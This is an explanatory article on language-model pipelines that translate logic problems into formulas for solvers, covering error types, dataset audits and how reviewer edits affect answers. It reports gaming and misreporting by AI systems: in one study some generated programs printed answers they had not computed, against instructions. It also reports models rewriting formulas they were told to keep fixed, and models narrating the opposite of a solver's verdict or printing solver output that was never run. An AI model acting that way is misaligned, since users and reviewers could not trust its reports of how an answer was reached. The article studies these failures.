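# Human-checkable formal steps in language-model logical reasoning

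## What is a reasoning pipeline with formal steps that a person can check?

A reasoning pipeline with formal steps is a computer system that uses formal logic to answer questions asked in ordinary language. A language model rewrites the problem as formulas, which together are called the formalization. A solver, a program that derives the consequences of formulas by fixed rules, then works out the answer from the formalization alone. Because the formalization is text, a person can read it, change a line and run the solver again.

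A simpler alternative is chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before it answers, as most models usually do. A person can read that reasoning too, but the answer need not follow from it, as Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) noted in *LOGIC-LM*. A solver's answer does follow from its formulas. If the formulas mean what the problem means, the answer is right, so a reviewer (the person who inspects the formalization and may edit it) has only the formulas to check. The design lets reviewers see the formal steps, but experiments are needed to find out whether they catch errors and whether their fixes improve answers.

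### The three stages

Pan and colleagues' system, Logic-LM, has three stages. In the first, a language model receives the problem, a description of the formal language's grammar and a few worked examples, and writes the formalization. Each formula in the examples appears next to its English sentence to help the model match the two, and this layout also suits a human reader.

Next, a solver works out the answer. Logic-LM had four solvers for different kinds of problem, including Prover9 for first-order logic and Z3 for puzzles from the American law school admission test. Finally, the system translates the solver's output back into words. Often a fixed rule is enough ("entailment" becomes "true"). For harder cases, Logic-LM could use a language model again, for example to turn "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3" into a statement that the convertible is the oldest.

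When the solver could not parse the formalization, Logic-LM used chain of thought instead, so a person checking the formulas would not be checking how the system reached its answer. With GPT-4 as the language model, this happened on about one in five problems in FOLIO before the system tried to repair its formulas. FOLIO is a collection of short stories with premises and conclusions that experts wrote in both English and logic.

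With GPT-4, Logic-LM reached a final accuracy (the share of problems for which the whole system gives the right answer) of 78.9% on FOLIO, against 70.6% for chain of thought. Today's models are much better than GPT-4, so these results are dated, but the design is still in use. *LINC*, also from 2023, paired a language model with a first-order logic prover. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) trains models to write formulas for the solver Vampire. *Know Your Limits* (2026) applies the same division of labour to legal text, partly because failures are easier to locate when the translator and solver are separate. Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, sells a version and describes it in *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*.

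### Five formulas about a nurse

A small problem is enough to show how the parts fit together. Every nurse who works nights gets a bonus. Dana is a nurse. Dana works nights or weekends. Dana does not work weekends. Does Dana get a bonus? In first-order logic, the usual target language for problems of this kind, the four premises and the question look like this:

1. ∀x ((Nurse(x) ∧ WorksNights(x)) → GetsBonus(x))
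2. Nurse(dana)
3. WorksNights(dana) ∨ WorksWeekends(dana)
4. ¬WorksWeekends(dana)
5. GetsBonus(dana) (the question)

Nurse, WorksNights, WorksWeekends and GetsBonus are predicates; each stands for a property that a person has or lacks. The name "dana" stands for one individual, and x is a variable that can stand for anyone. ∀x means "for all x", and ∃x, which this problem does not use, means "there exists an x". The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

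The arrow → means "if … then" in the limited sense that "A → B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Formula 1 therefore leaves open whether people who are not nurses, or nurses who never work nights, get bonuses.

The premises leave many details open, so many situations fit them. The answer is True if formula 5 holds in all of these situations, False if its negation holds in all of them, and Unknown (some authors write "Uncertain") if formula 5 holds in some and fails in others. Real systems search for proofs instead. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), the third answer covers every case in which the system proves neither the conclusion nor its negation, so it can also mean that a proof exists but the search missed it.

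For Dana the proof is short. Prover9 works by resolution, a rule that takes two "or" statements, one containing a claim and the other its negation, and joins whatever is left over. (A single claim counts as an "or" statement with one part.)

- Formulas 3 and 4 leave WorksNights(dana).
- Formula 1, rewritten without the arrow, becomes ¬Nurse(x) ∨ ¬WorksNights(x) ∨ GetsBonus(x).
- With dana in place of x, formula 2 removes the first part and WorksNights(dana) removes the second.

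What remains is GetsBonus(dana), so the answer is True.

### Why the formulas need a glossary

Anyone who followed that proof relied on meanings that the formulas do not contain. Nothing in formula 1 makes Nurse(x) mean that x is a nurse. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a sentence about a cube to the left of a tetrahedron, which can be written as Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A, B) or as P₁(c₁) ∧ P₂(c₂) ∧ R(c₁, c₂). The two formulas are logically identical; the first just has suggestive names. Brunello and colleagues argue that whether a formula is faithful to its sentence is not well defined until someone states what the symbols mean.

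A checkable formalization therefore needs a glossary that defines each predicate, such as Nurse(x) for "x is a nurse" and WorksNights(x) for "x works nights". Writing one can expose decisions that the English left open, such as whether a single night shift a year counts as working nights. The glossary also limits what later premises can express. One of the three formalizations that Brunello and colleagues give for "Every student passed some exam" uses a single predicate, PassedSomeExam(x). This is a defensible reading of the sentence, but its vocabulary cannot express which exam a student passed.

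Solvers are also far stricter about names than human readers are. *Instruct, Not Answer* points out that a solver treats "like" and "likes" as two unrelated predicates. If the model had written WorksNight in formula 3 and WorksNights in formula 1, the solver could not have finished the proof about Dana and would have returned Unknown. A good glossary helps the translating model avoid such mismatches. AWS uses descriptions of variables for the same purpose and calls them the most important single factor in translation accuracy.

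### Valid proofs from wrong formulas

If the model drops a bracket in formula 1, the solver cannot parse the formula and reports a syntax error. A semantic error changes the formula's meaning but still lets the solver parse it, so the solver reports no error and derives whatever follows from the formulas it has.

Kim and colleagues, who have language models write proofs in the formal language Lean 4, distinguish valid proofs from faithful formalizations. A proof is valid if Lean's checker accepts it. A formalization is faithful if its axioms, the statements that the checker takes as given, preserve the meaning of the English premises. The two properties are independent, so a valid proof can rest on a mistranslation. Mistranslations are common enough to matter. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) found that Google's open model Gemma 4 matched the corrected reference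 formulas for only 74% of the FOLIO entries they tested it on.

Now mistranslate Dana's first premise by turning the "if" round:

∀x (GetsBonus(x) → (Nurse(x) ∧ WorksNights(x)))

This means that everyone who gets a bonus is a nurse who works nights. The solver can still prove that Dana works nights, but it can no longer prove that she gets a bonus. The premises are consistent with her getting one or not, so the answer becomes Unknown.

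Brunello and colleagues found this error in MALLS, a collection of sentences and formulas that GPT-4 generated. The English sentence means that a vacation is relaxing if it has beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. The formula means the converse, that every relaxing vacation has both. The entry came from the part of MALLS that its makers said humans had checked.

In Dana's case, a reviewer who spots the reversed arrow can swap the two sides and rerun the solver, and the answer changes back to True, which is correct.

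A different mistranslation puts "and" where the "if" should be:

∀x (Nurse(x) ∧ WorksNights(x) ∧ GetsBonus(x))

This means that everyone is a nurse, works nights and gets a bonus. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) shows the same swap in a formula for "Tom likes every cat that is red". With "and" in place of "if", the formula means that everything is a red cat that Tom likes.

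It sounds like an error that nobody could miss, yet the answer about Dana is still True. It is the right answer for a wrong reason. The bonus now follows from the first formula alone, and the premises about Dana's job and shifts no longer do any work. To bring the error out, one has to ask about somebody else. Let Sam be a person of whom the premises tell us nothing. The right answer to "Does Sam get a bonus?" is Unknown, and the mistranslated premise yields True. (It also makes Sam a nurse.)

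| First premise as formalized | Faithful? | Does Dana get a bonus? | Does Sam get a bonus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a nurse works nights, then a bonus | Yes | True | Unknown |
| If a bonus, then a nurse who works nights | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Everyone is a nurse, works nights and gets a bonus | No | True | True |

Asking about Sam would not have exposed the reversed "if", because the wrong formula happens to give the right answer to that question. The errors people find therefore depend on the questions they ask.

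AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns about a mistake similar to the "and" mistake. If a formalized company policy states eligibility for parental leave without the conditions, everybody is eligible, and the system treats any statement to the contrary as impossible.

A milder case appears in the example Pan and colleagues use to illustrate Logic-LM. One premise is that Karen will download a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. GPT-4 wrote this as ∀x ((NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x)) ↔ Download(karen, x)), where ↔ means "if and only if". The formula also implies that Karen downloads only Netflix shows, which the English sentence does not. The question was whether "Black Mirror", a Netflix show that Karen does not download, is popular. Given the other premises, the answer is False with or without this mistake.

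### Two different gains

Scoring a system by its final answers cannot catch errors of this kind. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* that Logic-LM can be evaluated automatically by comparing Prover9's answer with the correct one, but that this does not guarantee that the formulas mean the same as the text. Evaluations therefore need to measure both final accuracy and translation accuracy, the share of formalizations that match a correct reference.

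Correcting a step is different from correcting an answer, so an experiment that measures only one doesn't show whether the other happened. If a reviewer changes the "and" in Dana's first premise back to "if", the step is corrected but the answer stays the same. The correction helps later, if someone asks about Sam. Another reviewer might see the reversed formula, distrust the answer Unknown, and replace the arrow with "and". The answer about Dana then changes from wrong to right, but the premise is still mistranslated.

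## Does the answer really depend on the step that the person sees?

When a reviewer swaps the two sides of Dana's reversed premise, the answer changes because the solver has only the formulas to work from. Other systems also show people a step that they can edit, such as a checklist or a scoring sheet, and sometimes the answer barely depends on it. A step is open to inspection and correction in a useful sense only if four conditions hold:

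- a person can see it;
- the system computes the answer from it;
- a person can edit it;
- an edit changes what it should change and nothing else.

The first two conditions, seeing and editing, are easy to meet because any text on a screen can be seen and edited. The other two concern what the system does with the text. In Dana's problem, turning the mistaken "and" back into "if" should change the answer about Sam, which came from the mistake, and leave the other four formulas as they were.

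### Editing a step without a solver

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' answers depend on the steps they write. In each of the four tasks, a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer, so every edit to the structure has exactly one right result. In the grading task, a model marked six to eight items on a chemistry rubric as true or false and then gave a score, which should have been the weighted sum of the items. The researchers then flipped some items and asked for the score again. The other tasks were checking a claim through yes-or-no questions, checking a statement against a table with a query, and tracing the variables of a short program to predict its output.

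The twelve models' answers often matched their own structures, but many of those matches disappeared after an edit. On three of the four tasks, the share of answers that matched both before and after the edit was around 20 percentage points lower than the share that matched before it. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 74% to 16% on program tracing. The program was still in the prompt, so a model that was good at code could work out the output from it without using the edited trace.

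On most tasks, the models followed an edit less reliably when it corrected a wrong structure than when it introduced an error, which is a problem because a reviewer's job is to make corrections.

Stronger instructions to follow the edited structure helped little. Extra training raised one model's score on the grading task from 52% to 73%, but its fact-checking score stayed at around 30%. Having an outside tool do the last step, applying the rule to the model's structure, worked much better. Across eight models, this shrank the gap to less than 3 points in most cases.

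These were small or old models (Qwen 3 ran with its reasoning mode off), so current ones may follow edits better. But the tool's advantage doesn't depend on how good the model is, because the tool receives only the structure and can't base its answer on anything else. The model can still miscopy the structure into its call to the tool, as the smallest models did with the rubric. A pipeline that sends its formulas straight to a solver avoids that problem too.

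### Why edits to formulas have predictable effects

Because a solver applies fixed rules, the same formulas give the same verdict every time, and if the verdict changes after an edit, the edit is the reason. (Time limits are a small exception. A solver that stops after ten seconds may find a proof on a fast computer and miss it on a slow one.)

Logic also tells the reviewer in advance which changes are possible. In first-order logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after someone adds another premise:

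If Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊨ φ.

Here Γ is the set of premises, φ is the conclusion, ψ is the new premise and ⊨ means "entails". A new premise in Dana's problem can therefore turn Unknown into True or False, but it cannot turn True into Unknown. Deleting a premise can turn True into Unknown, but never into False if the original premises were consistent. If a new premise contradicts the old ones, every statement follows, including that Dana gets a bonus and that she doesn't, so it helps to have the solver check for contradictions after each edit.

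Editing one formula by hand leaves the others unchanged, but a language model asked to make the same edit may rewrite other lines too. Some models have altered a formalization even when instructed to keep it fixed. Comparing the old and new text line by line catches these changes.

Even a manual edit can affect more than the reviewer intended, because formulas share predicates. If the reviewer redefines WorksNights(x) in the glossary as "x works only nights", formulas 1 and 3 both change meaning, although their text stays the same.

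The guarantee of a repeatable verdict weakens when a language model takes part in the reasoning. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues describe a system in which a prover handles "and", "or" and the quantifiers, while a language model judges whether atomic facts (single claims such as Nurse(dana)) are true. The system stores each judgment and reuses it within a session, but the model may judge the same fact differently in another session. Someone who edits a rule and reruns the problem in a new session could then get a different answer that the edit did not cause.

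### When the solver doesn't supply the answer

Logic-LM fell back on chain of thought when errors in its formulas stopped the solver, and how often this happened depended heavily on the problems. Pan and colleagues report that GPT-4's formulas ran on 99% to 100% of the problems in three collections with simple, mostly machine-generated text, but on only 32.6% of the law school admission puzzles. After GPT-4 tried to repair its formulas using the solver's error messages, that figure rose to 39.8%, and the figure for FOLIO rose from 79.9% to 85.8%.

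On the law school puzzles, before repairs, Logic-LM got 43.0% right overall and 60.0% right where the formulas ran. The formulas ran on 32.6% of the puzzles, so the solver contributed 0.326 × 60.0 ≈ 19.6 percentage points. Chain of thought contributed the other 23 or so, which means that more than half of the right answers came from reasoning that did not use the formulas.

The fallback also makes edits harder to interpret. Suppose a reviewer adds a missing bracket to a formula. The solver can now run, so the system uses it instead of chain of thought, and the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the line the reviewer fixed.

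The published code can also fall back on a random guess, according to SourcePulse's *Logic-LLM by teacherpeterpan*, a third-party summary. Readers can easily discount a guess if the system labels it, but a fluent chain of thought shown next to formulas can look as if it was derived from them. It is safer to return no answer, or to mark clearly which answers came from the solver.

Newer models still write formalizations that fail to run. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), three recent reasoning models wrote 2,000 programs for scheduling, planning and logic puzzles, of which 1,791 ran and produced output. Many of the failures came from Qwen3.8-27B, which called functions that Z3 does not have.

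Even when the solver reaches a verdict, the language model that puts it into words can report the opposite conclusion to the user, as Huang and Deng (2026) found in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. They recommend deriving the reported conclusion from the verdict by a fixed rule, as Logic-LM did for FOLIO. The system should also record that the solver ran, because a language model can print what looks like a solver's verdict without running the solver.

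### Where the formulas come from

A reviewer sees the formulas the model wrote, but not why it wrote them. Suppose a model works out for itself that Dana gets a bonus and then includes GetsBonus(dana) among the premises. The solver proves the conclusion at once, but the proof is worthless because the model put the answer into the problem. A careful reviewer could catch this, since no English premise matches the extra line.

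Amonkar and colleagues looked for this kind of shortcut. They instructed the models to write a program that would find the solution, and not to solve the problem themselves. Some programs stated the constraints and left the search to a solver, while others were written in ordinary Python and had to do the search themselves. The researchers then used another language model to compare each program with the reasoning that came before it.

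In 85% of cases, that reasoning already tried out possible values for the answer, and in 77% it stated a complete answer. Most programs then worked out the answer afresh. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9%, took something from the earlier reasoning:

- 47 printed an answer that they did not compute;
- 88 computed the answer but had some of the decisions already written in;
- 28 searched in a way that led to the answer the model had already found.

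Printing the answer outright was rare outside one setting. GPT-OSS-120B's Python programs for planning meetings accounted for 40 of the 47 cases.

Shortcuts like these carry over mistakes. When the model's earlier answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that just printed an answer was right. Of the 84 programs that worked out the answer afresh, 32% were right, so the search sometimes corrected the mistake. However, 37 of the 84 reached the same wrong answer as the earlier reasoning, perhaps because the model had misread the problem and then wrote the misreading into the program.

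A reviewer might find such a misreading by comparing the formulas with the text, but the formulas do not show what caused it. The model's reasoning might help, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provide at most a summary of it, and researchers disagree about how well a chain of thought shows how a model reached its answer. Correcting a formula does not remove the cause of the misreading, so the model may make the same mistake in the next problem.

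One remedy is to hide the details that the model would need to solve the problem. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This cut the amount of text the models spent on solving by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. Warnings in the prompt cut the share of reasoning spent on solving by only about a quarter. Placeholders work only if the details can be separated from the structure of the problem, and the researchers tested them on just two scheduling tasks.

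Researchers disagree about how much to trust the translation. Sadeddine and Suchanek, in *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment*, argue that anyone who distrusts a model's chain of thought has no reason to trust its translation into logic, since both happen inside the same black box. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Integration Brings Causal and Reliable Reasoning Proofs*, consider translation the easier task, because formulas stay close to the text and the model doesn't have to draw new conclusions. Translation is also easier to review, because a reviewer can compare each formula with a sentence, while a step in a chain of thought may depend on everything before it.

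### Turning a solver's search into a readable proof

A solver's verdict may be a single word, and the search behind it can be hard to follow. For example, Prover9 works with "or" statements that may look quite different from the formulas the reviewer approved.

A reviewer can trust the solver's logic without the proof, but the proof is useful because it shows which formulas the verdict depends on. With the mistaken "and" in Dana's first premise, for instance, the proof would use only that premise, and a reviewer who expected her job and shifts to matter would see that something was wrong.

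Yang and colleagues built a system called CaRing that produces such proofs. A language model translates the problem into Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and rules. The rule "All red, rough things are quiet" becomes:

quiet(X) :- red(X), rough(X).

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". To answer a question, Prolog looks for a rule whose left side matches it and then tries to prove each claim on the right side. It normally reports only the result. Yang and colleagues added a meta-interpreter, a Prolog program that runs other Prolog programs, to record which facts and rules each successful step used. They also changed the search to try short proofs before longer ones, because Prolog's usual method can loop forever.

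One of their examples has twelve facts and nine rules about four characters, and asks whether Anne is quiet. The proof needs one fact and four rules:

1. Anne is kind, and kind things are green, so Anne is green.
2. Green things are rough, so Anne is rough.
3. Rough, green things are red, so Anne is red.
4. Red, rough things are quiet, so Anne is quiet.

To check this answer, a reviewer has to compare five formulas instead of 21 with the text. If one is wrong, the reviewer corrects it and runs Prolog again, which produces a new proof. The proof is an output, so editing it would not change the answer.

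Yang and colleagues compared CaRing's proofs with reference proofs. They counted the fewest changes needed to turn one into the other, adding or removing statements and the arrows between them, and converted the count into a score:

similarity = 1 − changes / size of the larger proof

The size is the number of statements plus the number of arrows, and a wrong answer scores zero. With Code-LLaMA-34B, an older open model, CaRing answered 96.5% of questions correctly on ProofWriter, a collection of problems like the one about Anne, and its average proof similarity was 81.0%. With chain of thought, the same model answered 52.0% correctly and had an average proof similarity of 15.8%. A valid proof can lose points for differing from the reference, so the 81.0% is not the share of valid proofs.

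On school arithmetic problems, CaRing got only 42.2% of answers right, with a proof similarity of 22.9%, although both scores were higher than those of chain of thought with the same model. Prolog's steps are just as reliable in arithmetic, so the translation is probably the weak point. A clear proof may make a bad translation easier to spot.

### VANESSA and the links between phrases

Sadeddine and Suchanek reduce the language model's role further. Their system, VANESSA, keeps most of the original wording and uses fixed rules to split sentences into simple logical parts. A language model then judges only whether one phrase entails another, for example whether someone who "is a fan of bread" also "likes bread". A symbolic prover tries to prove the statement, then its negation, and answers Unknown if both attempts fail.

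In their main example, bread lovers like chocolate or cheese, while people who like to eat tomatoes hate even the idea of cheese. According to the premises, Lisa is a fan of bread and "the biggest tomato lover I know". Is she fond of chocolate? VANESSA answers yes with a 14-line proof, in which four lines rest on the language model's judgment:

- being a fan of bread means liking bread;
- being the biggest tomato lover someone knows means liking to eat tomatoes;
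- hating even the idea of cheese means not liking cheese;
- liking chocolate means being fond of it.

The interface draws the proof as a tree, with green arrows for logical deductions and gray arrows for these links between phrases. A user only has to check the gray arrows, which are much easier to read than formulas and which any English speaker can judge. For example, a user could dispute the link about tomatoes, since a tomato lover might just enjoy growing them. The user can also reword the premises and run the system again.

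Sadeddine and Suchanek tested VANESSA with small language models and with plain string matching instead of a language model. The table gives each method's best accuracy on three collections of problems.

| Problems | VANESSA, text matching only | VANESSA with a language model | LINC | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 88.3% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 64.7% |
| PrOntoQA | 39.0% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 68.9% |
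| FOLIO | 36.1% | 50.5% | 34.1% | 64.0% |

Text matching works well when the problems repeat the same wording but fails when they don't, as in FOLIO, where it found only 3% of the definite answers. The language model's links help there, but they also introduce mistakes, and on ProofWriter they lowered accuracy overall. In Sadeddine and Suchanek's results, LINC beats VANESSA with a language model on ProofWriter and on one of five further sets of problems, although they write that this version of VANESSA consistently beats LINC.

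Their claim that the links between phrases are the only parts of the proof that can fail is slightly too strong. Even without a language model, about 3% of VANESSA's definite answers on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA were wrong. The data may contain some errors, but fixed rules can also parse an English sentence incorrectly, so a green arrow could start from a wrong premise.

A proof tree also can't help when the system finds no proof. If the "if" in Dana's first premise is the wrong way round, the system answers Unknown and produces no tree, so the reviewer has to read all the formulas.

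## What mistakes do formalizations contain, and which of them does the solver let through?

A reviewer who has to read all the formulas needs to know what kinds of mistake to look for. Kim and colleagues compiled a list of mistakes for problems with several premises. They took the errors that occur within a single sentence from earlier work, including an analysis by Barker-Plummer and colleagues (2008) of 604,000 wrong translations by logic students. They added errors that arise between sentences, such as a missing premise, an invented one, or premises that contradict each other.

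Each row of the table contains one such mistake in the problem about Dana, with the other formulas unchanged. The right answer is True.

| Mistake | Formula | Meaning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | ∀x ((Nurse(x) ∨ WorksNights(x)) → GetsBonus(x)) | All nurses and all night workers get a bonus | True |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃x ((Nurse(x) ∧ WorksNights(x)) → GetsBonus(x)) | For at least one person, being a nurse on nights would bring a bonus | Unknown |
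| Wrong direction | ∀x (GetsBonus(x) → (Nurse(x) ∧ WorksNights(x))) | Everyone with a bonus is a nurse who works nights | Unknown |
| Wrong scope | (∀x (Nurse(x) ∧ WorksNights(x))) → (∀x GetsBonus(x)) | If everyone is a nurse who works nights, everyone gets a bonus | Unknown |
| Wrong negation | WorksWeekends(dana) in place of formula 4 | Dana works weekends | Unknown |
| Wrong predicate | WorksLate(dana) ∨ WorksWeekends(dana) | Dana works late or weekends | Unknown |
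| Wrong entity | Nurse(sam) in place of formula 2 | Sam is a nurse | Unknown |
| Dropped condition | ∀x (Nurse(x) → GetsBonus(x)) | All nurses get a bonus | True |
| Missing premise | Formula 4 left out | | Unknown |
| Invented axiom | GetsBonus(dana) added | Dana gets a bonus | True |
| Contradiction | WorksWeekends(dana) added next to formula 4 | Dana does and does not work weekends | True and False |

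The list also includes swapped arguments, as when Supervises(dana, sam) becomes Supervises(sam, dana).

The solver accepts all of these formulas because none contains a syntax error. Mistakes that weaken the premises, such as the reversed "if", prevent the solver from finding a proof, so the answer becomes Unknown. That is only a weak sign of a mistake, since "Uncertain" is the correct answer to 69 of the 203 FOLIO problems that Kim and colleagues used. With mistakes that strengthen the premises, such as the dropped condition, the solver still finds a valid proof. The answer about Dana stays right, but if she worked only weekends, the formula without the condition about nights would still give her a bonus.

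A contradiction is the most damaging mistake because every statement follows from it. Suppose the formalization contains an extra line, "Dana works weekends", which contradicts formula 4, "Dana doesn't work weekends". The extra line implies that Dana works weekends or owns a yacht, because an "or" statement is true when at least one of its parts is. Formula 4 rules out the first part, so Dana owns a yacht. The same two steps prove that she gets a bonus, and also that she doesn't. The system's answer may then depend on which of the two it tries to prove first.

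Sometimes the mistake is in the original English. Kim and colleagues found seven FOLIO problems with contradictory premises. In one story, the premise that James works in the lab is followed by the premise that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. A faithful formalization of that story has to contain the contradiction, and a reviewer who removed it would be changing the problem.

### What the solver reports

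Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, list the syntax errors that language models make when they write first-order logic. They include:

- a variable without a quantifier, such as WorksNights(x) with no ∀x or ∃x;
- a missing or surplus bracket;
- a symbol that the formal language lacks, such as ≥;
- English words left over after the formula;
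- a predicate with a varying number of arguments, such as Sees(tiger, mouse) in one line and Sees(mouse) in another;
- one name for both a thing and a property, as in Platypus(platypus).

Solvers such as Prover9 often report these errors, but a wrong quantifier, connective or predicate produces no message.

Only some solvers catch misspelled names. Prover9 treats Studen(x) as a new predicate and reports no error. Z3 requires a declaration for every predicate, so it reports an error unless the model has also declared the misspelled name.

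Fewer syntax errors do not guarantee right answers. Thatikonda and colleagues trained small models to write formulas for Prover9. After training, the share of Qwen3-4B's formalizations on FOLIO that ran rose from 6% to 60%. The model's accuracy was 40%, so about a third of the formalizations that ran led to a wrong answer.

Some evaluations use final accuracy as a proxy for semantic errors. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello and colleagues consider it a poor proxy. If the answer for a story is wrong, the score is the same whether the model mistranslated one sentence or all of them.

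A solver can detect some semantic errors if someone uses it to run the right test, such as checking whether the premises contradict each other. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a similar test for multiple-choice puzzles with exactly one right option. Their system discards a formalization if the solver accepts no option or more than one. They caution that an unfaithful formalization can still pass by singling out one option.

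In other kinds of problems, checking the solution independently can expose the mistake. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) covers combinatorial problems, in which a solver looks for an arrangement that satisfies a set of constraints. Because the solvers were sound, nearly all the wrong solutions came from the models' encodings. Encodings that were too loose let the solver return solutions that broke a real constraint, and encodings that were too strict led to valid but suboptimal solutions.

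### Errors in FOLIO and MALLS

Semantic errors are common even in formulas that people have written or checked. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello and colleagues audited 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. The FOLIO entries were 73 stories of about six sentences each and 202 single-sentence conclusions. They counted a story as wrong if any of its formulas was wrong.

Two reviewers with a background in logic, a PhD student and a research fellow, each reviewed half of the entries and then checked the other's half. They disagreed on 9.1% of the FOLIO entries and 7% of the MALLS entries about whether the original formula was correct, and on 10.2% and 13% about whether the English was ambiguous. They resolved these disagreements by discussion. They might have disagreed more often if they had each reviewed every entry independently instead of checking each other's work.

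| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Entries reviewed | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formalization | 42.5% | 42% |
| – with a syntax error | 10.5% | 3% |
| – with only semantic errors | 32.0% | 39% |
| Ambiguous English | 17.8% | 51% |

Three quarters of the wrong entries in FOLIO, and over nine tenths of those in MALLS, had errors that a solver does not report. The true proportions may be slightly higher, because some solvers accept misspelled names, which the reviewers counted as syntax errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports similar errors in FOLIO's training data, which the audit did not cover.

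The formulas for one FOLIO story, about a school club, contain several errors. They misspell "Student" as "Studen" and "bonnie" as "bonne", and they omit a bracket. They also translate "young children and teenagers" with an "or" that excludes being both. The formula for the conclusion, that Bonnie often performs in school talent shows, uses the predicate Perform, while the premises use PerformOftenIn. Because no premise contains Perform, a solver would return Unknown even if all the other formulas were correct. FOLIO's answer is also Unknown, so a test of final accuracy would not reveal the mismatch.

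In MALLS, some of the errors go back to the instructions for the people who checked the formulas. According to Brunello and colleagues in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, the instructions allowed either quantifier when a sentence has no explicit "every" or "some". For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", they accepted this formula:

∃x (Turtle(x) ∧ Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x))

It means that at least one turtle has a shell and can swim, but the sentence is most naturally read as a claim about all turtles. They also accepted ∃x (Turtle(x) → (Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x))), which would be true in a world without turtles, so a careful checker who followed the instructions would have approved both formulas.

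The audit found no errors in a control set of 213 formulas that logic students had written for textbook exercises. Instructors had already validated those formulas with an automatic tool, and the exercises use a limited vocabulary to describe a small world of geometric shapes.

FOLIO also gives an answer for each conclusion, so Brunello and colleagues ran the original formulas through Z3 and compared the results with these answers. The solver's result contradicted FOLIO's answer in 18% of cases. Most of the mismatches came from wrong formulas, but in about 2% of cases FOLIO's answer relied on background knowledge that the story did not state. The reviewers also corrected 17 of the 202 answers (8.4%).

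This comparison misses many errors. The audit found 117 wrong entries, each either a conclusion or a story with at least one conclusion. Even if every wrong story had only one conclusion, and that conclusion was also wrong, the errors would still affect at least 59 of the 202 conclusions (29%). For at least a tenth of the conclusions, then, a formula was wrong but the comparison did not reveal it.

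### What correcting the answer key changed

After the audit, Brunello and colleagues tested three models on the original and the corrected data. The table gives translation accuracy on FOLIO.

| Model | Original references | Corrected references | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 13.1 |

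The researchers measured these gains after correcting the reference formulas, which serve as the answer key, and the glossaries that the models received. They counted how many of the models' translations of the sentences were logically equivalent to the reference. Nobody edited a model's formulas, and the test did not involve answering questions, so the gains are not evidence that human corrections improve a pipeline.

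Some of the original references were wrong, so a model could lose a point for a correct translation. Correcting the references improved the measurement. The corrected glossaries may also have helped the models translate, but the experiment did not separate this effect from the improved measurement. It also does not show whether the solver's answers become more accurate when a reviewer corrects the formulas.

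### Sentences with more than one reading

Brunello and colleagues call a sentence ambiguous if, with the glossary fixed, at least two formulas that are not equivalent are defensible. They found six recurring types:

- "Either … or" may or may not allow both.
- "If" may give one sufficient condition or a complete definition.
- "A child has a mother" may be about every child or one particular child.
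- "Some pets" may require one pet or at least two.
- "The cube is red" may or may not imply that there is only one cube.
- A list of categories may or may not allow overlaps.

Whether "either … or" allows both options can change the answer. Suppose Dana works either nights or weekends, and she works nights. The statement that she works weekends is Unknown if "either … or" allows both, and False if it doesn't.

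"If" can have the same effect. According to one MALLS sentence, an organization counts as non-profit if its mission is charitable, its owners receive no profits and donations are its main support. If the sentence gives only a sufficient condition, an organization without a charitable mission may still be non-profit, so the claim that it is non-profit is Unknown. If the sentence is a definition, the claim is False.

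To settle such a case, a reviewer has to know what the writer meant or follow a convention, because both formulas fit the sentence. Brunello and colleagues, for instance, took "either … or" to mean that both options can't be true, and treated "if" as a sufficient condition unless the context suggested otherwise. Two reviewers with different conventions could keep reversing each other's edits, changing the solver's answer each time, even though neither had made a logical mistake.

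In FOLIO, 37 of the 49 ambiguous entries (76%) also had a wrong formalization, compared with 80 of the other 226 (35%). This is probably partly because long stories have more room for both problems. In MALLS, where every entry is a single sentence, ambiguous entries had wrong formalizations somewhat less often than the rest (37% against 47%).

### How errors add up over a story

A low error rate per sentence can still make many stories wrong. If a model translates each sentence correctly with probability p, and errors in different sentences are independent, it gets all n sentences of a story right with probability

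pⁿ.

If each sentence has a 95% chance of being formalized correctly and errors are independent, a six-sentence story has a 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% chance of being fully right. That chance falls to 26% at 80% accuracy per sentence and rises to 94% at 99%. Real errors are not quite independent. For example, one bad glossary entry can spoil several sentences of the same story. Such clustering leaves more stories fully right than the formula predicts.

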